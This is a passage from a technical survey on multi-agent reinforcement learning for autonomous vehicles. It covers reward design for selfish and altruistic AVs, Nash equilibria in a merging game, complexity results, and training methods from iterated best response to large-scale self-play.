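| Malicious | Lengthen humans' trips | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

Selfish AVs shortened the average trip, but the benefit went to the AVs. They crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The effect on human drivers depended on their destination, though, and some had shorter trips than before.

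The social objective gave nearly the same result as the selfish one. The altruistic objective was meant to reduce average travel time but raised it by 7 percent. Akman and colleagues conclude that altruistic behavior was hard to learn in their setting. Credit assignment is a likely reason. Each AV's reward used the average travel time of vehicles that set off within five minutes of it, which would be about 200 vehicles if departures were evenly spread. Saving a minute on one trip would change that average by only 0.3 seconds. The social AVs got a much clearer signal from their own travel time, so they may have learned mostly from that.

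Psarou and colleagues, from the same research group, addressed this by charging each AV for the delay it causes:

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\, m_i$$

Here e_i is the AV's own travel time, and m_i is the extra travel time it causes for everyone else, measured by rerunning the day without that AV. The weight β plays the same role as φ. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) similarly combines a vehicle's own delay with the burden it imposes on others, using an SVO angle for human drivers as well as AVs. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports an earlier test on a network with only two routes, where AVs with a term for their effect on others reached the best solution faster.

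AVs made up 40 percent of the 1,035 vehicles on the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany. Selfish AVs lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.7 percent. With β = 0.1, the increase was 1.1 percent, and the AVs' own trips did not get longer. The overall saving grew from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. Human drivers were still worse off than before the AVs arrived, and in this study they could not change their habits in response.

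Putting more weight on others did not keep improving results. In Ingolstadt, raising β to 0.2 improved the result for human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points but worsened it for AVs by 1.3 points. In Provins, a French town, overall travel time got worse when β reached 1. This is surprising because at β = 1 an AV can raise its reward only by reducing the total travel time of all vehicles, so the problem is probably in the learning. Removing one car can change who goes first at several intersections, so m_i may be a noisy measure of the AV's effect.

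The method also requires a lot of computation. With about 414 AVs and 10,000 simulated days of training, it needed more than four million extra simulations. Charging only the 40 percent of AVs whose routes affected traffic most cut the extra simulations by about 40 percent and kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. But charging only some AVs can leave them worse off than the rest. When Psarou and colleagues charged only the most influential 10 percent, those AVs' trips became 0.2 percent longer than before the switch, while the selfish AVs' trips became 4.2 percent shorter.

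## What is a best response, and can every vehicle have one at once?

A reward function scores an AV's driving, but which policy scores best also depends on what the other AVs do. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of every AV except AV i. A policy π_i is a best response to them if no other policy would earn AV i a higher expected return:

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi_i'$$

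An AV can have more than one best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each AV, in which each policy is a best response to the others. No AV can then raise its own return by changing only its own policy, though two AVs might both gain by changing theirs together. The set doesn't include policies for human drivers, because the transition function already accounts for their behavior.

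Transportation researchers have long used a similar idea for route choice, called dynamic user equilibrium, in which no traveler can shorten a trip by switching routes alone. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games*, Shou, Chen and colleagues (2022) let AVs choose the next road at every junction and define the outcome as a Nash equilibrium. They show that this equilibrium matches the dynamic user equilibrium if the AVs have perfect information and nothing in the traffic is random.

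### A yielding game

A stripped-down ramp scene shows how best responses work. R needs a gap, and each AV decides once, at the same moment, whether to yield or keep going. AV 1 yields by speeding up and AV 2 by slowing down, and either is enough to let R in. Yielding costs an AV 1 point. If neither yields, R forces its way in and each AV loses 4. Both AVs can see R. In each cell below, AV 1's reward comes first:

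| | AV 2 yields | AV 2 keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **AV 1 yields** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **AV 1 keeps going** | 0, −1 | −4, −4 |

AV 1 does best to keep going if AV 2 yields, and to yield if AV 2 keeps going. The same holds with the roles reversed, so there are two equilibria in which exactly one AV yields.

In a third equilibrium, each AV yields at random with probability ¾. If AV 2 yields with probability q, AV 1 gets −1 by yielding and −4(1 − q) on average by keeping going. These are equal when q is ¾, so any choice by AV 1, including yielding with probability ¾, is a best response. The same holds for AV 2. Both yield in 9 cases out of 16, and neither yields in 1 case out of 16. Together, the AVs lose 2 points on average, compared with 1 point when exactly one yields.

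AV 1 therefore generally has no optimal policy until AV 2's policy is specified. Keeping going may be the best policy against one AV 2 and the worst against another. In a single-agent problem, the optimal policy is well defined because the transition function is fixed, but here the transitions AV 1 faces depend on AV 2's policy. The exception is a dominant policy, which is best whatever the others do.

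### Fixing the other policies

Once the other policies are fixed, AV i faces an ordinary POMDP. If the other AVs use only their current observations, its transition function is:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \sum_{o_j} G_j(o_j \mid s)\, \pi_j(a_j \mid o_j)$$

Here a₋ᵢ lists the other AVs' actions. The inner sum is the probability that AV j takes action a_j in state s, averaged over everything it might observe there. The same kind of averaging put human drivers into P, and a similar average gives AV i's expected reward.

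Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, applied this reduction to a small poker game with eight cards. They point out that a best response to fixed opponents never needs randomness, because a POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. An AV may randomize in equilibrium, but only among actions that are equally good for it.

They also computed best responses to the game's equilibrium policies. These earned exactly the equilibrium payoff, 0.0625 coins per game for the dealer, but differed from the equilibrium policies. Where betting and not betting were equally good, the equilibrium policy mixed them in particular proportions, and the best response did not have to. Those proportions keep the opponent from gaining by changing policy. In the yielding game, "always keep going" is a best response to an AV 2 that yields three quarters of the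 time, but if AV 1 adopts it, AV 2 should start yielding every time.

If the other AVs have memories, the state of AV i's problem has to include those memories. Suppose AV 2 keeps slowing for two seconds after it last saw a car on the ramp, and R is now behind the barrier. AV 2 will slow down if it saw R a second ago and hold its speed if it never did, even though every vehicle has the same position and speed in both cases. A state that lists only positions and speeds would not be Markov for AV 1's problem.

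Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, add the other agents' complete observation histories to the state, but these soon become too numerous. You, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*, avoid this by giving each agent a finite-state controller, which is a fixed set of memory nodes. Each node n prescribes an action ψ(n), and each new observation o moves the controller to a next node η(n, o). With two AVs, AV 1's problem then has this transition function:

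$$P_1(s', n' \mid s, n, a_1) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \psi(n)) \sum_{o_2':\ \eta(n, o_2') = n'} G_2(o_2' \mid s')$$

AV 2 acts according to its node, the traffic moves, and AV 2's new observation determines its next node. The sum covers all the observations that would lead to node n′. If AV 2 has five nodes, AV 1's problem has five times as many states as the road does, however long the drive lasts. AV 1 sees neither the full state nor the node, so it keeps a belief over both. You et al. also include the agent's own latest observation in the state to account for sensor errors that affect several agents at once.

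The memory a best response needs depends on what the AV can see. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that if every agent sees the full state and the others remember only the last K steps, a best response needs no more than K steps of memory. When observations are private, a longer memory can still help.

### When each AV has to spot R for itself

Now let R be present only 10 percent of the time. When R is present, each AV detects it with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and neither AV ever detects a car that isn't there. A policy must specify what the AV does when it detects R and what it does when it doesn't.

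If an AV sees nothing on the ramp, the probability that R is there anyway is 0.02/0.92, or about 2 percent. An AV that keeps going then loses at most 0.09 points on average, while one that yields loses 1. So keeping going is dominant when the ramp looks empty.

If AV 1 sees R, it doesn't know whether AV 2 has too. Suppose AV 2 yields whenever it sees R. AV 1's expected loss is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if it keeps going and 1 if it yields, so it keeps going. If AV 1 never yields, AV 2's best response is to yield whenever it sees R, since it would otherwise lose 4. These two policies form an equilibrium, and so do the same policies with the roles swapped. In another equilibrium, each AV yields with probability 15/16 when it sees R, which makes its overall probability of yielding to R ¾, as before.

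The table compares these equilibria with a rule that both AVs yield on sight. Totals add up both AVs' rewards, and all figures are for cases in which R is present:

| Who yields on sight | Total if both always see R | Nobody yields | Total if each sees R 80% of the time | Nobody yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AV only | −1 | 0% | −2.4 | 20% |
| Both, at random (mixed equilibrium) | −2 | 6.25% | −2 | 6.25% |
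| Both, always | −2 | 0% | −1.92 | 4% |

A second yielding AV is wasteful when both AVs always see R, but it is a useful backup when each can miss R. Private observation therefore reverses the ranking of the three arrangements, and relying on one AV to yield becomes the worst of them.

A selfish AV doesn't provide this backup because it would bear the whole loss from yielding and get only half the benefit. If AV 1 also yields on sight, the chance that nobody yields falls from 20 to 4 percent. Each AV gains 0.64 points from this, but AV 1 loses 0.8 points by yielding 80 percent of the time.

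Better sensors can even make the outcome worse. AV 1 relies on AV 2 to yield only if AV 2 detects R more than 75 percent of the time. At a detection rate of 70 percent, both AVs yield whenever they detect R, because it is in their own interest. Nobody yields in 9 percent of cases, and the total is −2.12. Both figures are better than those of the one-yielder equilibrium at a detection rate of 80 percent.

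All of this assumes that the AVs miss R independently, but glare or heavy rain could make both miss it at once. If they always missed R together, nobody would yield in 20 percent of cases under either rule, and having both yield on sight would lower the total from −2.4 to −3.2.

### Shared rewards and altruism

If one fleet operator owns both AVs and gives them the total as a shared reward, the best joint policy is for both to yield on sight. A joint policy that is optimal under a shared reward is always an equilibrium, because if an AV could raise the reward by changing only its own policy, the joint policy wouldn't be optimal.

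Both AVs can yield on sight in equilibrium without fully sharing their rewards. Suppose each AV weights its own reward by cos φ and the other's by sin φ, where φ is its SVO angle. Suppose also that AV 1 has seen R and AV 2 yields on sight. By yielding, AV 1 lowers its own expected reward by 0.2, from −0.8 to −1, and raises AV 2's by 0.8, from −1.6 to −0.8. It therefore yields if 0.8 sin φ is greater than 0.2 cos φ, which holds when φ is above about 14 degrees. Above that angle, the one-yielder equilibria disappear and both AVs yield on sight. Neither AV gives any weight to R in this calculation, and giving R some weight would lower the threshold.

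An AV can also be too altruistic here. Above about 89 degrees, it gives so little weight to its own delay that it yields to an empty ramp in case it has missed a car.

*The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) studies such shifts in two-player games with continuous actions and quadratic costs, including one in which two agents coordinate their paths and avoid a collision. For some combinations of angles, the equilibrium actions grow without limit, even though both players are trying to help each other. A real car would reach its braking or steering limits first, but a designer who assumes that a slightly larger φ always means slightly more considerate driving could be wrong.

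A shared reward doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium either. Nair and colleagues use a puzzle in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure, with equal probability. Each agent can open a door or listen. With only one step, the team's average reward is −2 if both agents listen and −15 if both open the left door. But if one agent opens the left door, the other lowers the average to −46 by listening or −100 by opening the right door. Both opening the left door is therefore an equilibrium, and the team can do better only if both agents change at once.

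### Which equilibrium?

In the yielding game with full sight, the two equilibria in which only one vehicle yields are equally good for the pair, so the AVs only have to settle on the same one. Bernstein and colleagues, writing about partially observable stochastic games, call this the problem of equilibrium selection and note that it is simpler when agents cooperate. A designer who plans all the policies centrally can pick either equilibrium.

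Competing companies may pick different equilibria. Suppose company A trains its AVs so that the car in front of the gap always yields, and company B trains its own so that the car behind always yields. Each fleet is in equilibrium with itself and loses 1 point per encounter. If A's car is in front and B's is behind, both yield and they lose 2. If B's car is in front and A's is behind, neither yields and they lose 8. When the order is random, mixed pairs lose 5 points on average, even though each company could truthfully report that its policy is a best response in its own tests.

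This problem doesn't arise in two-player poker, or in any other two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that all equilibria in such a game have the same value, and that an equilibrium policy guarantees that value against any opponent. Traffic isn't that kind of game, so an equilibrium policy has no such guarantee. In the yielding game, an AV can be sure of not losing 4 only if it yields every time. Right-of-way rules help by specifying which equilibrium all cars, including human-driven ones, should play, but they don't cover every negotiation over a gap.

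### Does an equilibrium always exist?

Every vehicle can have a best response at once if the game has a fixed number of steps, finitely many states, actions and observations, and agents with perfect recall, meaning that each remembers everything it has observed and done. Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020), in *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, note that such a game can be written as a finite tree. Classic results by John Nash and Harold Kuhn then guarantee at least one equilibrium, possibly with random choices. With perfect recall, an AV can make those choices step by step or, equivalently, draw a complete deterministic policy at random before it sets off.

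For a drive with no fixed end, discounting gives nearly the same guarantee. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) defines an ε-Nash equilibrium as a set of policies in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Suppose rewards stay between −4 and 4 and γ = 0.9. Everything after the first 86 steps can then change an AV's return by less than 0.005, so an equilibrium for those 86 steps, followed by any behavior, is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the endless game with ε = 0.01. Without discounting, even this guarantee can fail, because games of infinite duration with partial information may have no ε-Nash equilibrium, according to *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (2024).

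Real AVs don't remember everything, and many learned policies use only the current observation. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) credits Fink and Takahashi with proving that when every agent sees the full state and discounts later rewards, the game has a memoryless equilibrium, in which each agent's choice depends only on the present state. With other objectives, one may not exist. The same paper constructs a fully observed game in which each of two players only wants to keep the play inside a safe set of states forever. This game has no memoryless equilibrium, although memoryless policies can come arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

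Under private observation, the result for discounted games doesn't automatically carry over, because two different states can look the same to an AV. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a penalty shoot-out in which forgetting leaves no pair of policies stable. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, but has forgotten the first choice by then. The shot works only if the two choices match. If the goalkeeper favors neither side, the shooter does best to pick the same side every time. But then the goalkeeper should always jump to that side, and the shooter should switch. If the shooter instead randomizes at each choice, the two choices often don't match.

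An equilibrium exists again if the shooter can toss a coin once and stick to the result, but that requires a form of memory. A memoryless AV could have a similar problem if it had to commit to a maneuver over several steps and its observation didn't show which maneuver it had started. Its speed and position in the lane usually do show this, so the problem is probably less serious in driving than in the shoot-out.

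An equilibrium is easier to guarantee when the AVs share a reward. The best joint memoryless policy is an equilibrium as long as the AVs can switch only to other memoryless policies. An AV with memory might still improve on it.

Short memories may also be enough for an approximate equilibrium. Sang and Maheshwari let agents use only a window of recent information and find an equilibrium of that simpler game. They prove that it is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, and that ε shrinks toward zero as the window grows, provided that old information gradually loses its influence. That condition is plausible for positions and speeds, but less so for a driver's type, since a rude maneuver a minute ago can still be informative.

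The proof also assumes that what agents infer from their common information doesn't depend on their policies. The ramp scene violates this, since what AV 1's acceleration reveals about the ramp depends on AV 1's policy.

*Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (2017) replaces a large population of agents with an infinite one, in which each agent responds only to the population as a whole. An equilibrium policy for the infinite population is an approximate equilibrium for a large finite one, where proving that an exact equilibrium exists is very difficult. This method could suit a city full of AVs choosing routes, but it suits the ramp scene badly because AV 2's best response depends on what AV 1 does, not on what the average AV does.

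### How hard is it to find one?

The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of decisions. In the yielding game, an AV has two possible observations and two actions, which makes four deterministic policies. If the AV instead observes and acts every half second for five seconds, a policy must specify an action for each of 2,046 possible histories, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits. Searching through all of them is infeasible, so the question is whether an algorithm can avoid that search.

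In their paper on decentralized control, Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether a team with a shared reward can reach a given total is complete for the class NEXP, even with two agents and fewer time steps than states. NEXP contains the problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess correctly whenever it had a choice, and "complete" means that no problem in the class is harder. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency.

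Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Two agents each receive a location on a huge grid and must choose a tile for it without knowing the other's location. Neighboring tiles have to fit together, and the agents lose reward if their choices clash. To be sure of avoiding a clash, they must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. AVs with private observations face a milder version of this task, because each must act in a way that suits whatever the others might have seen.

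| Problem | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete (efficiently solvable) |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Cooperating agents with memoryless policies | NP-complete |
| Cooperating agents that use their full histories | NEXP-complete |
| Competing teams | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |
| Partial observations and an infinite horizon | Undecidable |

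Except for the last row, these results are for a limited number of steps. In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved the result for competing teams, where the question is whether one team has policies that give all its members a positive return whatever the other team does. An NP oracle is a hypothetical device that instantly answers any question in the class NP, so the problem is at least as hard as NEXP even without the oracle. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen reached the same class under a different definition of rational competition. Both models assume more hostility than ordinary traffic involves, since rival robotaxi companies don't normally try to ruin each other's trips.

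"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Partial observations can make a problem undecidable even with one agent. Without discounting, even finding a nearly optimal policy is undecidable in general, according to *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*. With discounting, an algorithm can ignore the distant future and still get arbitrarily close to the best return, and Buffet and colleagues give a method that finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in finite time for two players with opposite interests.

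Memoryless policies make the cooperative problem much easier in theory, because a designer can write down a set of them compactly and compute its value in polynomial time. But even the best memoryless policy may be poor, as with an AV that forgets R once the barrier hides it.

Some kinds of structure also make the problem easier. Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, consider teams whose observations together reveal the full state. If each agent's movements and observations are independent of the others', and only the reward connects them, the problem drops to NP-complete. AVs on the same road are nearly the opposite case. They may have separate rewards, but each one's movements limit what the others can do, and the problem then stays NEXP-complete. The difficulty falls again if agents affect one another through only a few events. This is more hopeful for highway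 traffic, where most pairs of cars never interact and those that do often interact for just a few seconds.

These results describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with the size of the problem, and those cases resemble the tiling puzzle more than a road. They don't show that a particular merge is hard to solve. The yielding game, for example, has two agents with private observations, yet it can be solved by hand.

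A low complexity class does not make a traffic problem easy either, because the classes measure effort relative to the size of a table that lists every state. With 100 possible positions and 30 possible speeds for each of four vehicles, that table has 81 trillion states, so even the "efficiently solvable" single-agent problem cannot be solved in practice without approximation.

The results rule out a general method that is both fast and exact, so a designer who trains several AVs together usually can't know whether the result is optimal, or even an equilibrium. As a partial test, the designer can fix all the policies but one and search for a better response for the remaining AV. Any improvement shows that the policies are not an equilibrium, and its size is a lower limit on ε. Finding no improvement proves little unless the search was exhaustive, because finding a best response for even one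 AV is hard.

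## How do vehicles compute or learn best responses?

Since no general method is both fast and exact, designers start with a set of policies and improve them step by step. The result depends largely on how many AVs update their policies at once, and on whether they keep separate policies or share one.

### One AV at a time

In iterated best response, the designer holds every policy fixed except AV 1's, computes AV 1's best response, and gives AV 1 that policy. The designer then does the same for AV 2 against AV 1's new policy, and keeps cycling through the AVs until a full round changes no policy. Each policy is then a best response to the others, so the AVs have reached a Nash equilibrium. Stopping after a set number of rounds gives level-k reasoning, which some researchers use to model human drivers.

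Suppose both AVs in the yielding game initially keep going and then update one at a time. AV 1 switches to yielding, AV 2 has no reason to change, and the process stops. If they updated simultaneously instead, both would switch to yielding, then both would switch back, and this would repeat forever.

Best responses can cycle even when vehicles take turns updating. Suppose AV 1 wants a lane to itself on a two-lane road, while AV 2 wants to follow close behind AV 1 to save energy. AV 1 picks the left lane, AV 2 follows, AV 1 moves right, and AV 2 follows again. In the only equilibrium, each AV picks a lane at random with equal odds, and the process doesn't settle there if every update gives an AV a definite lane. *Safe and Human-Like Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2022) notes that taking turns can fail to converge even when an equilibrium without randomness exists.

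One remedy is to keep the old policies and train each new one as a best response to a mixture of them. AV 1 then trains against an AV 2 that could be in either lane. Methods of this kind are called policy-space response oracles, one of the four families in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Another remedy is to design the costs so that cycles can't occur. A potential game has a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as an AV's cost whenever that AV alone changes its plan. Every such change that lowers the AV's cost therefore lowers Φ. Since Φ was higher at every earlier set of plans, the AVs can't return to one, and with finitely many plans the process has to stop.

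Liu, Tseng and colleagues use a form of driving cost that has this property. Leaving out constant weights, the cost to car i of a joint plan a, and the potential, are:

$$C_i(a) = c_i(a_i) + \sum_{k \neq i} c_{ik}(a_i, a_k), \qquad \Phi(a) = \sum_i c_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<k} c_{ik}(a_i, a_k)$$

The first part, c_i, depends only on the car's own plan and covers costs such as discomfort or driving below the desired speed. The second part penalizes closeness to every other car and must be the same for both cars in a pair (c_ik = c_ki). Cars can still differ in aggressiveness through the weight each puts on c_i. The lane chase doesn't fit this form because closeness lowers AV 2's cost and raises AV 1's.

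A planner can also minimize the potential function Φ directly, and the minimum is an equilibrium. This takes one optimization, whose size grows in proportion to the number of cars, while iterated best response takes many optimizations, and their number can grow exponentially. But Φ counts each pair's risk once, although both cars bear it, so the minimum may be riskier than the plan with the lowest total cost across all cars.

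This planner assumes that every car's position and speed are known. With private observations, computing each best response requires solving a POMDP, for example with the finite-state controllers of You and colleagues. If the AVs share a reward, their best responses still can't cycle, because the team's return acts as a potential function. But the AVs may stop at a poor equilibrium, like the two agents who both open the left door.

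### Rollout, and a highway bottleneck

In multi-agent rollout, the AVs choose their actions one at a time within each time step, starting from a base policy they all know. AV 1 simulates each of its possible actions, assuming that all the AVs otherwise follow the base policy, and picks the best. Each later AV does the same, given the choices already made. The number of options to compare therefore grows only in proportion to the number of AVs. If the AVs share a reward, see the full state and simulate accurately, the result is never worse than the base policy.

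Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe their method in similar terms in *A Multi-Agent Rollout Approach for Highway Bottleneck Decongenston in Mixed Autonomy*, but their algorithm trains the AVs one at a time, improving each AV's policy while the others' policies stay fixed. On the road, the AVs act at the same time and don't observe each other's actions. Each observes its own speed, its distance to the end of the bottleneck, and the number of vehicles in each lane of each road segment.

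They simulated a stretch of the Shenhai Highway in Shanghai where three lanes become two. The AVs controlled only their acceleration and shared a reward based on the average speed of all vehicles. After two rounds of updates, average travel times were as follows:

| Method | Congested, with 6 AVs | Varying traffic, 10% AVs |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 563.5 s | 168.7 s |
| MATD3 (a separate learner for each AV) | 347.3 s | 158.0 s |
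| MAPPO (explained below) | 311.2 s | 154.7 s |
| Updating in turn | 309.2 s | 152.8 s |

All three methods do far better than no control in the congested case. The lead over MAPPO is only about two seconds in both cases, and with only one figure reported per method, differences between training runs could explain it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that a round of updates, in which each AV in turn picks the best action given what the others do, never lowers the team's expected reward. The proof assumes that each AV finds the exact best action for the true state. The simulated AVs saw only part of the state and improved their policies by approximate learning, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

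### Everyone learning at once

The simplest way to train several AVs is to let each one learn on its own, as if the others were ordinary traffic. In Q-learning, an AV keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the return it will get if it takes action a after observation o and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, it receives reward r and a new observation o′, and updates the estimate:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\right]$$

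The term in brackets is the difference between the AV's new estimate and its previous one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference to add to the previous estimate. With a single agent that sees the full state, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

When several vehicles learn at once, the correct values keep changing, which researchers call non-stationarity. Toghi and colleagues express this as an inequality in which the probability of the next state, given the same current state and the same action by one AV, differs if any other AV's policy has changed.

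For example, suppose both AVs in the yielding game have so far trained with partners that always yield. Each correctly values keeping going at 0 and yielding at −1. When they meet, with α = 0.1, both keep going and get −4, so each lowers its estimate for keeping going to −0.4, then to −0.76 after a second encounter and −1.08 after a third. Both then yield, except when they occasionally try another action at random. If AV 1 keeps going once while AV 2 yields, AV 1's estimate rises to −0.98, just above −1, so from then on AV 1 keeps going and AV 2 yields. Chance has decided which equilibrium they reach. In the lane chase, two such learners could keep chasing each other.

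Most driving studies replace the table of Q-values with a deep Q-network, a neural network trained to make the bracketed term as small as possible. The network usually learns from random samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer. When several vehicles learn at once, the buffer fills with encounters in which the other vehicles drove differently than they do now. Some earlier methods discard these outdated samples or give them less weight.

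### One AV learns, then all copy it

Toghi and colleagues reduce the problem by training one AV at a time and sharing its policy with the others. The AVs first fill a replay buffer with simulated merges. One AV then makes a few updates to its network while the others stay frozen, and the others copy its new weights. The AVs take turns doing this until the policy stops changing. Since each turn is short, no AV's environment changes much at once. Training used 15,000 episodes, and repeated runs led to similar policies.

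Most of each episode is plain highway driving, which teaches little about cooperation. The AVs therefore draw training samples according to distance from the merging point, which worked better than the more common practice of choosing them by reward.

In the printed algorithm, the AVs finish collecting data before any training starts. If this is taken literally, freezing the others would have no effect, because the stored data would stay the same. Freezing would matter if the AVs collected new data between turns.

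The freezing resembles iterated best response, but the copying changes what the method can find. All the AVs run the same policy, so one AV never keeps an improvement to itself. In the yielding game, suppose that both AVs yield with the same probability and have no way to tell their roles apart:

| Common probability of yielding | Average reward per AV | Reward for an AV that alone always keeps going |
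|---|---|---|
| 75% | −1 | −1 |
| 87.5% | −0.94 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

The best common policy is to yield 87.5 percent of the time. It isn't an equilibrium for selfish AVs, because either one would gain by never yielding. But if AV 1 did so and AV 2 copied it, each would get −4. The equilibria in which exactly one AV yields are better for the pair, averaging −0.5 per AV, but a common policy can reach them only if the AVs' observations show which one is in front.

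Small updates with copying move the common probability toward 75 percent, the mixed equilibrium, if rewards are selfish, and toward 87.5 percent if the reward is shared. A good common policy is a sensible goal for a single fleet, but the operator can't learn from it what a rival company's AV could gain by driving differently.

### A critic that sees everything

A simulator provides the full state, including what each AV can't see. Centralized training with decentralized execution uses this information only during training, when a critic, usually a second neural network, estimates the expected return V(s) from the full state. Each AV's policy uses only that AV's observations, so it can run without the critic after training.

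The critic's job is to judge how much better or worse things went than expected. The simplest version of this advantage is:

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose AV 2 holds its speed because the ramp looks empty, and R then comes out from behind the barrier and forces it to brake. A critic that receives only AV 2's observations would predict a higher return than AV 2 gets, and the shortfall would count against holding speed. A critic whose input includes R already predicts a lower return, so the shortfall is smaller and AV 2 is penalized less for an event it couldn't foresee. AV 2 still can't react to R before seeing it.

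The policy then shifts toward actions with positive advantages. With θ now standing for the weights of a policy network that all the AVs share, the direction of change is:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_i \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})\right]$$

Large changes are risky, because the advantages come from data that the old policy collected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) therefore limits each change. Its multi-agent version with a central critic is MAPPO, which maximizes:

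$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}{\pi_{old}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}$$

The clip function keeps the ratio ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2, the value Liu, Wang and colleagues use, and the old policy slows down half the time in some situation. If slowing down turns out well, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases L, but raising it further adds nothing. If slowing down turns out badly, there is no benefit in lowering its probability below 0.4.

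Small steps also make each AV's partners change slowly, which reduces non-stationarity but does not remove it. A single team advantage leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved. Toghi and colleagues describe an alternative, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), whose critic also takes the joint action as input to estimate each agent's contribution.

At best, MAPPO finds a policy that no small change would improve, so a much better policy may still exist even when all vehicles share a reward. If they have separate rewards, the result depends on what the designer chooses to maximize. Fan and colleagues used MAPPO to train their stop-or-go AVs to maximize the average of the AVs' individual rewards plus one traffic term for the whole intersection. This training favors a good result for the group, even if one AV could do better for itself.

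Liu, Wang and colleagues object that MAPPO needs a fixed number of agents and has trouble converging when there are many. The first objection doesn't apply to every version, since Fan and colleagues' version handles an intersection where the set of AVs making decisions changes all the time.

### Self-play at scale

In self-play, copies of the learning policy drive the other vehicles throughout training. As the policy improves, so do the copies, and the traffic becomes more demanding without anyone designing harder scenarios.

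The largest published example is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple trained one network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. The training used no human data or human driver models. Each road user has its own random reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others tend to run red lights. The policy can't observe other road users' weights or goals and has to respond to whatever they do.

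Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. Training used PPO and skipped samples whose outcome the critic had predicted well, which made up as much as 80 percent of the total.

Some skills appeared only after billions of simulated steps. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After a billion steps, the cars avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes. After 10 billion, cars from the far lane sometimes got through, and after 100 billion, every car did. The full training run had over a trillion steps.

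The finished policy beat the best specialized controllers on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax driving benchmarks without training on any of them. It collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long simulation with all vehicles set to drive safely, a car covered more than 3 million kilometers, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. This isn't comparable to American drivers' rate of one police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometers, because every other driver in the simulation was a careful copy of the same policy.

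The nuPlan result alone doesn't show that self-play is necessary. Gigaflow scored 93.8 there, less than a point above the controller in *CaRL*, which trained on a thousandth as much data. Despite this difference, the two needed similar amounts of computing because Gigaflow simulates much faster.

Public simulators have made such training much faster. *GPUDrive* (2024) reached about a million steps per second, although *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GPUDrive controls only vehicles, has no traffic signals, and is much slower under realistic settings. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that PufferDrive runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used PufferDrive to train on 20 billion steps in 15 hours, whereas an earlier study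 with a slower simulator needed five days for 140 million. These policies all receive lists of nearby objects, while *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that work directly from images.

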